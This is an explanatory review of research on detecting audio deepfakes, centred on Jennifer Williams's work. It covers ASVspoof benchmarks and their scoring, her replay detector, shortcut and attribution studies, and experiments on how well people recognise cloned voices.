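# Jennifer Williams on detecting audio deepfakes and the limits of detection

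## How fake-speech detectors are built and scored, with Williams's 2019 detector as the example

An audio deepfake is speech that a neural network has made or altered and that can fool a listener. The best-known kind comes from voice cloning, which produces new speech in a particular person's voice from a sample of it. According to *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2026), an attacker needs a sample of a few seconds. Detectors are models, now mostly neural networks, that label a recording as either bona fide (a real person speaking) or spoofed (synthesised, converted or replayed to pass for a live person). How much anyone should trust a detector depends heavily on the recordings used to test it.

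Jennifer Williams, an assistant professor at the University of Southampton, works on the security and privacy of speech technology. After studying linguistics, she spent five years on the technical staff of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre, where she built prototypes of text and speech systems. An earlier Southampton staff profile, *Dr Jennifer Williams*, dates her Edinburgh PhD to 2021. In that project, Williams (2021) proposed a way to separate several components of a speech signal at once, such as speaking style and recording environment, and named deepfake detection among the uses. The biography in the European Association for Biometrics' *Voices That Lie* (2026) describes her as the elected Secretary General of the International Speech Communication Association, the field's scientific society, and a former chair of its security and privacy group, and mentions commissions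 from the UK Home Office. NIST, the US national standards institute, lists her on its forensic standards subcommittee for speaker recognition, and by May 2026 she was an affiliate member of the one for video and imaging.

### Kinds of spoofed speech

Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, distinguish four ways to attack a system that recognises voices. The oldest is impersonation, in which one person imitates another; how often this fools software is still uncertain. In a replay attack, someone records the victim, perhaps secretly, and plays the recording back. This takes no expertise and only cheap consumer equipment, and it works well because the voice is the victim's own. Text-to-speech generates speech from written words, while voice conversion changes one speaker's recording into another's voice. In 2019 the last two were generally too difficult for a lay person,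 but public toolkits have since removed that obstacle.

Cloning is text-to-speech or voice conversion based on a small sample of the target's voice, rather than a fifth method. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, says the term probably came from a project that made synthetic voices for people with motor neurone disease.

The defence also depends on whom the fake is meant to deceive. Some banks use speaker verification, software that checks whether a voice belongs to the person it claims to be. A detector that protects this software is called a countermeasure, whereas "deepfake detector", as King notes, implies that the target is a human listener. Both can use much the same models, but in different circumstances. A bank holds a recording of the real customer, so a poor clone may fail the identity check even if the countermeasure misses it. Someone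 who hears a clip on social media has no such second check, and the clip may have been compressed several times.

### The ASVspoof challenges

Much of what researchers know about detectors comes from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges that grew out of a conference session in 2013. The organisers release a dataset, teams build detectors with it, and the organisers compare the teams' scores with answers they withheld. The 2015 edition covered text-to-speech and voice conversion, and the 2017 edition covered replay. The 2019 edition covered all three, in two separate tasks.

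The logical-access task resembles telephone banking, with the attacker injecting synthetic or converted speech straight into the line. For physical access, the organisers give the example of a microphone on the door of a goods warehouse, where the attacker has to play a recording aloud. The 2021 edition added a deepfake task. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ASVspoof 2021*, designed it around fakes that people post online to ruin a reputation or spread disinformation. The task involves no speaker verification, and the organisers applied the kinds of compression that social media use to the audio.

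Each dataset has three parts. Teams fit their models on the training part, choose settings on the development part, and submit scores for the evaluation part. In 2019 the organisers started from studio recordings of 107 English speakers and put each speaker in only one part. For logical access, six synthesis systems produced the fakes in the training and development data. The evaluation data contained fakes from two of those six and from eleven others. The organisers withheld the details until the contest ended, because a real defender does not know in advance what an attacker will use.

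Tests include unseen attacks, meaning spoofing methods absent from the training data, because detectors can fail on them. In 2015, detectors caught familiar attacks almost perfectly but did very badly on one new text-to-speech system. King attributes this to the detectors having been fitted to low-level quirks of the signal processing in the systems used for training. In the 2019 physical-access task, "unseen" had a weaker sense, because the particular rooms and devices were new but their categories were the same as in training.

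For ASVspoof 5, held in 2024 with 53 teams, the organisers replaced the studio recordings of about 100 speakers with home recordings of almost 2,000. They also added adversarial attacks, which alter a fake to mislead the software. In a companion paper on the data, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) describe steps to remove shortcuts found in earlier datasets, such as differences in the silence around the speech.

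### Two ways to score a detector

A detector gives each recording a score, higher for speech more likely to be real, and someone has to choose the threshold below which it rejects a recording. A stricter threshold stops more fakes but also rejects more real people. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the detector rejects the same percentage of real recordings as it accepts of fakes. Williams's 2019 detector had an EER of 9.15%, so at that threshold it would reject 915 of 10,000 real recordings and accept 915 of 10,000 fakes. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. One team in 2019 had an EER of 92.64%, most likely because it submitted its scores reversed, with higher scores for speech more likely to be fake.

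The EER is a single number and requires no assumptions about where the detector will be used, which is why papers still report it. For ASVspoof 5, however, Wang and colleagues made it a secondary measure. They argue that a working system must fix its threshold before it receives the recordings, and that the two kinds of error are seldom equally harmful. The rarity of fakes also matters. If one call in twenty is spoofed, the rate that Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, assumed when they set the penalties for errors in that challenge, then 10,000 calls would include 500 fakes. A detector with both error rates at 9.15% would flag about 454 of them. It would also flag about 869 of the 9,500 genuine calls, so roughly two out of three flagged calls would come from real people.

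In 2019 the organisers ranked the entries by another measure, the tandem detection cost, which scores the detector together with a speaker-verification system that the organisers supply. Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *ASVspoof 2019*, assigned a penalty to each kind of mistake, weighted it by how often the occasion for that mistake was expected to arise, and added up the results at the threshold that gave the lowest total. A score of 0 means the detector makes no errors, and 1 means it is no more useful than accepting every recording.

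The weights in the cost function depend on the attack. One voice-conversion method in 2019 raised the speaker-verification system's EER only from 2.48% to 3.92%. Missing such a fake does little harm because the speaker-verification system will usually reject it, so the cost function penalised rejecting a real user 26 times as heavily as missing one of these fakes. This way of scoring suits a bank, but Todisco and colleagues thought the EER might be more appropriate for fake audio where no speaker verification is used.

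### The 2019 replay detector

In *Speech Replay Detection with x-Vector Attack Embeddings and Spectral Features*, Williams and Rownicka (2019) describe the detector they entered in the physical-access task while both were at the University of Edinburgh. The detector had to distinguish live speech at a microphone from a recording of the same person being played back. Replayed speech has travelled through the air twice and through a loudspeaker once, so it carries extra echo and distortion from the equipment.

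The organisers simulated these effects in software. They combined three room sizes, three levels of reverberation and three distances between talker and microphone to make 27 acoustic environments. The attacks varied in how close the attacker stood when recording the victim and in the quality of the loudspeaker, with three levels of each, giving nine attack types. The training set held 54,000 recordings, of which only 5,400 were bona fide.

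Williams and Rownicka began with spectral features, numbers that describe how a sound's energy is spread over its frequencies. They compared six varieties and chose sub-band spectral centroid magnitude coefficients. This method divides the range from 100 to 8,000 hertz into 40 bands and measures the energy in each in a way that can distinguish two signals even when their average energy is equal. Because the recordings differed in length, Williams and Rownicka resampled each one to ten time steps, producing a grid of 400 numbers per recording.

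Williams and Rownicka combined these spectral features with an embedding, a list of numbers by which a neural network represents a recording, so that similar recordings have similar numbers. Other researchers had designed this type of network to tell speakers apart. Williams and Rownicka trained it instead to tell apart 270 recording conditions, one for each combination of 27 environments and ten kinds of speech (genuine speech and nine types of attack). It correctly classified about 85% of the training recordings they had set aside. They then took the 512 numbers from the network's sixth layer, compressed them to ten and scaled them down so that they would not outweigh the spectral features. They reasoned that echo in a recording may come from the room or from a replay, so a model with some information about the room can allow for it and should work better on recordings from unfamiliar rooms.

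The combined 410 numbers went into a small convolutional neural network, which slides short filters along its input to pick out local patterns. During training, its first layer added a little random noise to the numbers to keep the network from fitting the examples too closely. Three convolutional layers followed, and then a single output between -1 for spoofed and +1 for bona fide. According to the paper, a drawback of the function that produces this output is that it tends to push scores towards the two ends, so the detector rarely gives an intermediate score for a doubtful recording.

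| System | EER, development data | EER, evaluation data | Tandem cost, evaluation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral features alone | 8.47% | – | – |
| Embeddings alone | 31.9% | – | – |
| Both, without the noise layer | 9.16% | – | – |
| Both, with the noise layer (the entry) | 7.74% | 9.15% | 0.235 |
| Stronger baseline | 9.87% | 11.0% | 0.245 |
| Weaker baseline | 11.9% | 13.5% | 0.301 |

The entry beat both of the organisers' baselines, which used older statistical models, on both measures. It beat the stronger one modestly in EER and narrowly in tandem cost. The embeddings did poorly alone, with an error of about 32%, and helped only when combined with the spectral features, where they cut the development error from 8.47% to 7.74%. The noise layer mattered more, since without it the same combination did worse than the spectral features alone. The result was unremarkable compared with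 the rest of the field, as 32 of 50 teams beat the stronger baseline and the best reached an EER of 0.39%.

What the embeddings captured may be of more lasting interest than the score. They separated long reverberation from short and poor loudspeakers from good ones, but carried little information about the size of the room or the distance at which the attacker made the recording. When the replay device was near perfect, the replay was much harder to tell from live speech. The organisers' own breakdown of the results also showed that detectors caught low-quality replays reliably and struggled with high-quality ones. An attacker with better equipment leaves less evidence. In the simulation, the top grade of loudspeaker added no distortion, so the main clue left was the sound's second trip through the room.

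The simulated rooms also made the detectors look more accurate than they were on real recordings. In *ASVspoof 2019*, Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report a hidden test on real replays, recorded at three sites, that did not count towards the ranking. The five best single-model entries all had EERs below 2% on simulated data, but between roughly 20% and 41% on the real replays. The stronger baseline's EER rose only from 11.04% to 12.73%, so it did better than all five. Nautsch and colleagues think background noise in the real recordings is the most likely cause. Another team's entry, ranked fifth, included a network with the same 270 classes that Williams and Rownicka had used, and its EER rose from 0.77% to 31.67%. The published comparison covers only the leading teams and the baselines, so it does not include a result for Williams and Rownicka's detector on real replays.

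Williams and Rownicka trained and tested their 2019 detector only on replayed speech, which is a different problem from cloning, and the detector is older than the cloning systems now in circulation. A replayed recording contains the victim's real voice and only words the victim really spoke, so the evidence of fakery comes from the room and the loudspeaker. A clone can be made to say anything, and any evidence of fakery comes from the synthesis system. If the attacker sends the cloned audio file straight down a telephone line or posts it online, there may be no second room or loudspeaker to detect.

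## What benchmark experiments show about detectors and new synthesis methods

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) described a flaw in the logical-access part of ASVspoof 2019, the standard dataset of the time. A detector of cloned speech needs to recognise traces of the synthesis system, but in this dataset the silence before the first word was an easier clue. Nicolas Müller of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute, led the work, and Williams was one of the five co-authors.

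### The silence study

Real recordings in the dataset tended to have much longer silences at the start and end than the fakes did. Developers of text-to-speech systems usually cut the silence from the training speech because pauses of arbitrary length make training harder, so the finished systems produce speech with almost no pause around it. Silence length is therefore a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with whether speech is fake.

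To test how well this shortcut works alone, Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network using only the length of each recording's leading silence. It reached an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation data, where guessing would give 50%. It did worse on the development data, at 31.1%, because the synthesis systems with the most revealing silences were mostly in the evaluation set. The same method gave EERs of 19.9% and 17.4% on the logical-access and deepfake tasks of ASVspoof 2021, so the newer data had the problem too.

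They then trained three larger networks of different designs on normal audio features, with and without the silence at the ends of the recordings. In some runs the network received only a random 2.4-second slice, which did not always include the start of the recording.

| Audio given to the networks | ResNet, evaluation EER | CNN, evaluation EER | LSTM, evaluation EER | All three, development EER |
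|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 5.87% | 7.48% | 8.33% | 0.15–7.08% |
| Random slice | 24.68% | 20.02% | 19.05% | 0.61–4.50% |
| Whole recording, silence trimmed | 27.23% | 26.27% | 27.28% | 0.68–8.83% |
| Random slice, silence trimmed | 29.13% | 25.47% | 25.62% | 0.34–6.44% |

Without reliable access to the silence, all three did worse on the evaluation data than the network given only one number. RawNet2, an official baseline for the 2021 challenge that works directly on the sound wave, showed the same pattern, with its EER rising from 3.6% to 15.5% after the researchers trimmed the silence. In a last test, they trained an LSTM, a network that processes a recording step by step, on untouched audio and trimmed only the evaluation recordings. Its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.3%.

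Müller and colleagues concluded that models trained on this dataset may classify speech primarily by the length of the silence. Their experiments better support a weaker claim, that detectors could have used this shortcut. Only the one-number experiment isolates duration, and it does not show that RawNet2 or any other detector relied on it. Trimming removes not only the silence's length but also its faint background noise and microphone hum, which the researchers regard as legitimate evidence because a synthesis system may not imitate them perfectly. Random slicing also leaves a network with less speech to judge.

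The largest jump, to 35.3%, is the hardest to interpret. Trimming only the test recordings makes them different from the audio used in training, and some of the jump may come from that mismatch. The RawNet2 result may have the reverse problem, because the description of that experiment suggests that the researchers trimmed only the training recordings. A cleaner test would keep the silence in every recording and make its length the same for real and fake speech. Müller and colleagues proposed balancing the lengths of silence to repair the dataset, but did not test this in an experiment.

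The development scores in the table suggest that the networks could recognise familiar synthesis systems from the speech alone, and that silence accounted for much of their apparent success with unfamiliar ones, though the paper does not discuss this. Without silence, the networks still did well on the development data, where the systems were familiar (the CNN had an EER of 0.68%), but the errors rose to about 26% on the evaluation data, where most systems were unfamiliar.

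Later work supports part of the finding. King cites research by Ge and colleagues (2022) showing that detectors rely on the non-speech parts of a recording. He also cites a detector whose developers trimmed the silence from its training data and still got one of the best results on ASVspoof 2019, so a detector can score well on that dataset without relying on silence. The organisers of ASVspoof 5 mention the silence study among the warnings they received about earlier datasets. For the new dataset, Wang and colleagues reduced the differences between real and fake recordings in silence, total length and peak volume.

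### Attributing a fake to the system that made it

A year later, three of the same researchers turned to attribution, or working out which synthesis system made a fake. In *Attacker Attribution of Audio Deepfakes*, Müller, Dieckmann and Williams (2022) use "attacker" to mean a synthesis set-up (the model's design, training data and settings), not a person, so two fraudsters with the same set-up would count as one attacker. The method starts from audio already known to be fake.

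They compared two kinds of signature. The first was a set of 16 acoustic measurements, such as pitch, loudness and jitter (small irregularities in the timing of the voice's vibrations). A simple classifier using these measurements, trained on 90% of the ASVspoof 2019 logical-access data and tested on the rest, identified the correct source for 56.96% of recordings. Random guessing among the 20 classes (19 synthesis systems and real speech) would be right 5% of the time. The second signature was an embedding of 256 numbers from a network trained to place recordings from the same system close together, an idea related to the recording-condition embeddings in Williams's 2019 replay detector. Accuracy rose to 97.10% with these embeddings.

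That figure applies to new recordings from systems used in training. As a harder test, the researchers left four systems out of training. For these they report no accuracy, only how tightly each system's recordings clustered, measured by the average variance within a class (lower is tighter). The embeddings did group recordings from the unseen systems, but much more loosely than those from the familiar ones. The variance was 0.46 for the unseen systems, 0.19 for the familiar ones and 0.83 for the acoustic measurements.

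An investigator could use clusters like these to infer that several clips might have a common origin, but not to identify the tool. Even that inference needs more evidence than the variance, which describes how close together one system's recordings lie and doesn't directly measure whether two systems overlap. The researchers also found clusters in the ASVspoof 2021 data, but couldn't check whether these matched real systems because the organisers had not yet released the labels.

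Silence may have helped here as well. The silence study found that the length of silence varied between synthesis systems, so the network could have recognised some systems partly by their pauses. The paper cites that study, but its description of the method doesn't mention trimming silence. How much this contributed to the 97.10% is unknown.

Attribution has since become its own research area, often called source tracing. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 conference session on it, which included methods for recognising that a fake comes from an unknown system and for testing whether two fakes share a generator. The 2022 clusters had seemed to show that something close to the second task would be possible.

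### Why detectors miss unseen attacks

If a network can tell synthesis systems apart with 97% accuracy, each system must leave fairly distinctive traces, at least in that dataset. A detector can then score well just by learning the traces of the systems in its training data. This is how King explains why the 2015 detectors had trouble with a new system. He thinks the basic problem with the usual approach is that the more a detector depends on examples of known fakes, the more specific it becomes to the methods that made them. He cites work in which nearly trivial changes to a generator made some detectors fail, even though the generator was in their training data. King finished his survey in May 2025 and made only minor edits before its release in November 2026, so it does not cover the newest detectors.

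For *AUDETER* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues built a collection of about three million fake clips from 11 text-to-speech systems and 10 vocoders, the components that turn a description of a sound into a sound wave. In one experiment they trained a detector on fakes from a single text-to-speech system and repeated this for five systems. The average EER was between 9% and 17% on fakes from text-to-speech systems, but between 44% and 50% on fakes from vocoders, which is little or no better than guessing. *SpeechFake* (2025) has a similar result for eight recent generators. Errors were low on the generator used for training and inconsistent on the others.

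Detectors also make more errors when the real speech is unfamiliar. When the AUDETER researchers tested the same five detectors on real recordings from a different collection, together with matching fakes, the average EER on text-to-speech fakes rose to between 46% and 67%. Detectors may be recognizing real speech by the microphones and speaking styles in their training data, in which case they can mistake a real person using a different microphone for a fake.

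ASVspoof 5 shows that an attack need not be advanced to be hard to detect. In the closed condition, where teams could train only on data the organisers supplied, the hardest attack to detect was MaryTTS, an old type of synthesiser that joins pieces of recorded speech. Two modern cloning systems were the easiest. In the open condition, where teams could use models already trained on other speech, MaryTTS became one of the easiest attacks, and the hardest was YourTTS, a cloning system from a public toolkit.

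After the challenge, Wang and colleagues invited the five best open-condition teams to run their detectors on other datasets, and four agreed. Each test used 3,000 real and 3,000 fake recordings. One of the datasets, In-the-Wild, contains real and fake clips of 58 celebrities and politicians, taken from social networks and video sites.

| Test data | Lowest EER of the four | Highest EER of the four |
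|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.30% | 4.33% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.40% | 12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, logical access | 16.27% | 26.63% |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | 13.13% | 25.57% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfake | 10.63% | 14.87% |
| In-the-Wild | 6.85% | 14.71% |

With one exception, every score outside ASVspoof 5 was above 10%. The detectors had adapted to one dataset. Better synthesis cannot fully explain these scores, because most of the tests used older fakes than the ones the detectors handled well.

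Compression and noise make detection harder because they can blur or cover the traces of synthesis. The clearest figures come from the SAFE challenge, in which Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues (2025) ran the teams' detectors on audio that no team had access to. The audio came from 21 sources of real speech, including podcasts, phone calls and old radio, and 13 synthesis systems. Teams had to choose their own thresholds in advance. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real recordings correctly passed as real. Guessing would score 0.5.

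In the first round, the best team's detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.87 on unaltered fakes, 0.80 on fakes that the organisers had compressed or otherwise processed, and 0.66 on fakes they had deliberately disguised. It caught 79% of the unaltered fakes but only 39% of the disguised ones, and it correctly identified 92% to 95% of the real recordings in all three tasks. Its balanced accuracy on unaltered audio also varied by generator, with 0.98 for one and 0.68 for another.

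The other teams' results were less regular. Three of the top five caught a larger share of the processed fakes than of the unaltered ones. These detectors may have been reacting to the compression rather than recognising the fakes more easily, because the organisers processed only the fakes and not the real recordings.

Neural codecs, which compress audio with a neural network, were the hardest form of compression for detectors in ASVspoof 5. Wang and colleagues point out that these codecs can leave traces in real speech that resemble those of a synthesis system. King expects the codecs to spread to online video and internet calls. Genuine speech would then contain their traces too, so a detector that looks for them would be of little use.

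### What has improved

The biggest gains have come from self-supervised speech models. Developers train these networks on large amounts of unlabelled speech, nearly all of it real, and then adapt them to detection with a smaller set of labelled examples. The detector therefore starts with a detailed model of human speech and relies less on a few known fakes. In ASVspoof 5, teams that used such models had substantially lower error rates for every class of attack, including the adversarial ones. *Multilingual Dataset Integration Strategies for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Ali, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which self-supervised features with a simple classifier cut the EER across eight datasets from 30.9% to 8.8%.

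Broader training data also helps. Ali and colleagues combined a self-supervised model with recordings in nine languages and fakes from more than 70 text-to-speech systems, and came second in two of the three SAFE tasks. Wang and colleagues used the AUDETER data to reduce the best EER of one self-supervised detector on In-the-Wild from 7.46% to 4.17%. Variety in the real speech mattered as much as variety in the fakes. The same detector's EER was 12.13% when the real recordings came from only one collection, even though the training data still included fakes from every system.

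The two improvements work best together. In another AUDETER test, both the synthesis systems and the collection of real voices were new to the detectors. Broader training cut the self-supervised detector's average EER from 22.0% to 1.8%, but RawNet2, a much smaller network, improved only from 33.2% to 28.4%. This is the strongest evidence here that what detectors learn can carry over to unseen generators. However, the new systems were of the same general kinds as those in training, and the AUDETER researchers expect even a collection of this size to become outdated.

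Detectors now score far better on ASVspoof 5 than they did in the 2024 challenge. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a paper on another detector, reports that a public leaderboard listed four commercial detectors with EERs between 0.38% and 0.79% in November 2026. The paper's own detector caught at least 99.9% of the fakes from 15 of the 16 attacks. The comparison with 2024 is only approximate because the challenge restricted the training data teams could use, and the leaderboard does not document which part of the evaluation data it uses.

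A very low error on a public dataset is also weaker evidence about unseen attacks than it was when the dataset was new. Developers can now study ASVspoof 5 freely, and some train on parts of the benchmarks on which they later report results. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) reports training on the official training portions of several test collections, though it notes that the test portions often contain different synthesis methods. *Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, compared detectors on 14 datasets and found that many had high error rates on data unlike their training data.

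Wang and colleagues trained the same self-supervised detector on different ASVspoof datasets and tested each version on 14 collections. Replacing the 2019 training data with ASVspoof 5 lowered the average EER from 17.0% to 11.7%, and adding the older data back made little difference. Performance still varied widely between collections. The version trained on ASVspoof 5 alone had an EER of 2.5% on In-the-Wild and 21.7% on Codecfake, a collection of fakes made with neural codecs.

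## What listening experiments show about people as detectors

Detection software usually works on a recording after the event, so someone who answers the phone has to judge the voice by ear. In *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (2021; final version 2022), Müller, Pizzi and Williams measured how well people can do this by having them play an online game against a detector.

### The online game

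In each round, the player could listen to one clip as often as they liked before deciding whether it was real or fake. The game then showed the right answer and the detector's answer. Each clip had a 50% chance of being real. The clips came from the evaluation part of the ASVspoof 2019 logical-access data, in which 13 synthesis systems produced the fakes. The researchers excluded anyone who played fewer than ten rounds, leaving 14,912 rounds by 472 people.

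One of the two detectors could exploit the silence shortcut, and it was right 95% of the time, against 80% for people. The other, RawNet2, was used with the silence at both ends of each clip removed, and it performed much more like the players. Its accuracy on each type of clip differed from theirs by about ten percentage points on average, and it mostly struggled with the same attacks. RawNet2 and the players were both right only about 50% to 60% of the time on fakes from two advanced text-to-speech systems, based on Tacotron 2 and WaveNet, but more than 95% of the time on three other attacks.

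One attack was hard for the detector to spot but not for people. Its developers had trained the part that produces the sound wave against a second network that tried to recognise fakes. Müller and colleagues suggest that this training removed traces a machine could use but left ones that people could hear.

### How the game chose its fakes

Some of the 13 attacks were so crude that players almost never missed them. To avoid wasting rounds on these, the game gave each attack a weight, w = 1 − acc/(1 + 0.03), where acc is the share of that attack's fakes that players had spotted so far. An attack spotted half the time had a weight of 0.51, and one spotted 99% of the time had a weight of 0.04, so the game chose the first about 13 times as often. The 0.03 kept the weight above zero, so even an attack that everyone spotted came up occasionally.

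This rule lowers the average accuracy on fakes. If the game had only those two attacks and played them equally often, players would spot about 75% of the fakes. Under the rule, they would spot about 53% with the same listening ability. The average therefore reflects the game's mix of fakes, which is harder than the dataset as a whole. The comparison with the detector is still fair in this respect because both judged the same clips.

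The 80% figure is also in some doubt. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) puts the players' accuracy over the same 14,912 rounds at 72.8%, and neither paper explains the difference. The 80% may be players' accuracy after some practice. Among people who played at least 20 rounds, accuracy rose from 67% in the first ten rounds to 80%, then stopped improving even though the game kept showing them the answers. For someone who has never practised, 67% is probably the better estimate.

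Native English speakers did slightly better than others, and accuracy fell with age. The researchers thought older players might have less experience of digital media or might not hear the high frequencies where signs of synthetic speech often appear. Self-rated IT experience made no difference, although only 32 players put themselves in the lowest of the five categories.

It is hard to infer from these results how often a cloned voice would succeed on the phone. The players were volunteers who had time to replay each clip and knew from the on-screen question that it might be fake. The synthesis systems date from 2019 or earlier. These conditions probably made the fakes easier to spot than a good clone in an unexpected call. On the other hand, the game's clips lacked the context of a phone call, in which the person using the clone has to ask for something, and a strange request can arouse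 suspicion however good the voice is.

### Newer voices

Later experiments used much better clones. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people with ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-synthesis service, and asked 300 listeners whether single clips were real. Listeners did better with longer clips and with unscripted speech. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, also used ElevenLabs clones. Their listeners called the clones human 58% of the time and real voices human 62% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and background noise from all the clips, which took away some clues listeners might have used.

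Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, cloned the voices of four newsreaders with TorToise, a free system, and tested 30 people in a laboratory. Doing a simple number-spotting task during the clips made no significant difference to accuracy (66% with the task and 68% without). Accuracy rose to 75% when participants watched news footage that did not show the speaker, but this part always came last, so practice may have helped.

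Müller and Choong ran the largest of the newer studies, repeating the original game with the same interface and sampling rule. They collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people, covering 138 synthesis systems. The table also uses their figures for the original game.

| Study | Listeners | Fakes | Real clips judged real | Fakes judged fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 472 | 13 systems from ASVspoof 2019 | 72.7% | 72.9% |
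| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | ElevenLabs clones | 67.4% | 60.8% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | ElevenLabs clones | 62% | 42% |
| Gohsen and colleagues, audio only | 30 | TorToise clones | 70% | 63% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 138 systems | 64.1% | 71.2% |

Players of the 2026 game spotted almost the same share of fakes overall as players of the original, but that average combines easy and hard systems. They spotted 75.4% of fakes from an older family of text-to-speech systems and 85.9% of those from ASVspoof 5, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which is close to Barrington and colleagues' result for ElevenLabs. A scammer can choose the tool, so the commercial figure is more relevant to fraud than the average.

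Practice again helped only for about the first 20 rounds. The other findings about players replicated less well. In 2026, age and native language made no meaningful difference, and self-rated IT experts scored about four points higher than other players.

Müller and Choong also write that software beat people by more than 20 points in both studies. The software accuracy they give for the original game, 95.5%, matches the detector that could use the silence shortcut. RawNet2 without the silence had no such lead. The 2026 detector was right 94.5% of the time, but its developers trained it partly on unpublished data, and the paper does not show that the 138 systems were new to it. Its accuracy fell to 83.7% on one modern family of systems, which generate speech piece by piece, as a language model generates text. Müller's affiliations on the paper include Resemble AI, a company whose synthetic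 voices were in the test.

### Whether people now distrust real speech

Müller and Choong's main claim in the 2026 study is that people increasingly distrust authentic speech but are no worse at hearing the signs of synthesis. Players judged 72.7% of real clips correctly in the original game and 64.1% in the new one, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed.

However, the two games used different real recordings. The first used studio speech, while the second used an audiobook-style corpus and recordings from ASVspoof 5 and In-the-Wild. Some of the recordings in the second game may simply sound more artificial, especially after compression.

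Better fakes can also make real recordings less believable. Lavan and colleagues played 40 real voices to two groups of 50 people. The group that heard them alongside generic AI voices judged 81% of the real ones to be human, while the group that heard them alongside clones judged only 62% to be human. That gap is more than twice the fall that Müller and Choong found, and a change in public attitudes can't explain it, because both groups were tested on the same day. A third group, which heard all three kinds of voice together, judged 72% of the real ones to be human.

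The shift towards suspicion is also smaller than the fall in accuracy on real clips suggests. With equal numbers of real and fake clips, the reported accuracies would mean that players answered "fake" about 50% of the time in the original game and 54% in the new one. Greater suspicion alone should have led players to catch more fakes, but they caught slightly fewer, so real and fake speech had probably become harder to tell apart as well.

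Listeners also doubted real recordings in an older experiment. In *Warning*, by Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), they took almost a third of real clips for fakes, even though they received no feedback. Mai and colleagues thought the briefing was partly responsible because it mentioned deepfakes. In one of the newer experiments, by Lavan and colleagues, participants instead tended to answer "human" when comparing clones with real voices.

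People reject a lot of genuine speech when an experimenter asks them to look for fakes. It is still unclear whether they have become more distrustful in daily life. Researchers could test this better by playing the same real recordings in different years to listeners who had not just heard a series of convincing fakes.

### Scam calls and familiar voices

In one experiment, Barrington and colleagues played 304 people two clips and asked whether the same person was speaking, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. They rarely said yes when the clips came from two real people with similar voices. A clone can therefore pass for a particular person even with listeners who can tell similar speakers apart, which is closer to what a scammer needs than a voice that just sounds human.

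In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) asked 22 people to judge whether the voices in 16 clips were human or AI. The clips were openings of scam calls about bank fraud, unpaid tax and prizes. The listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They treated pauses and filler words as signs of a real person, but the researchers had scripted these into both the human and AI clips. The human clips came from just two people reading aloud, and a scripted "um" may sound false in anyone's voice, so the below-chance score may be partly due to these particular recordings.

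Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, also report a below-chance result, but from a different kind of task. They had 47 people mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial, and scored every 0.2 seconds separately. Someone who marked one second of a ten-second fake would have been right to suspect it but would still have missed most of it, so the score is not comparable with the percentages in the table. They also varied the instructions and sometimes labelled the source as trustworthy. They found that neither had an overall effect on accuracy, but all the participants already knew they were looking for fakes.

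*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes the experiment closest to a real scam, which had only 14 participants, in seven pairs of relatives or friends. In the calls, one member of a pair heard the other's cloned voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found that this combination was highly persuasive, and the participants saw no immediate defence except a code word agreed in advance. The study used interviews rather than accuracy scores, so it gives no estimate of how often such calls would work.

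### The Michael Caine study

On 18 August 2026, Williams and Ben Gibb-Reid, a researcher in language and linguistics at the University of York, announced a study of a very well-known voice, that of the actor Michael Caine. Members of the public will hear genuine recordings of Caine and a replica that ElevenLabs made under licence. The study will test how well they can tell the two apart, according to the University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026). Gibb-Reid also plans to look for linguistic features that might mark a voice as authentic. The team had published no results by early December 2026.

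Most of the experiments above used strangers' voices, so listeners could judge only whether a clip sounded human. Many people know how Caine speaks, so they can also judge whether a clip sounds like him. Testing people with his voice is therefore closer to the situation of hearing a fake of a politician or a relative, but it is unclear whether familiarity will help. Gohsen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake only 37% of the time. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, people rated clones of their own and a friend's voice as less trustworthy than the recordings, or about as trustworthy, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher. Those ratings suggest that people notice flaws in a voice they know well, though the participants were not trying to identify fakes.

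YorVoice, a University of York project, funds the study. Gibb-Reid has also worked on another YorVoice project, described in the University of York's *Deepfakes as forensic evidence*. The project aims to give forensic analysts, who currently have no established method, a way to decide whether a disputed recording is fake.

ElevenLabs has a commercial interest in the result, because a finding that listeners cannot distinguish its replica from Caine would advertise the product. Caine joined the company's marketplace for famous voices in 2025, according to The New Daily's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI audio company* (2025), and other companies can ask to use the replica in their own projects. ElevenLabs' chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, said such research would help the company defend against misuse.

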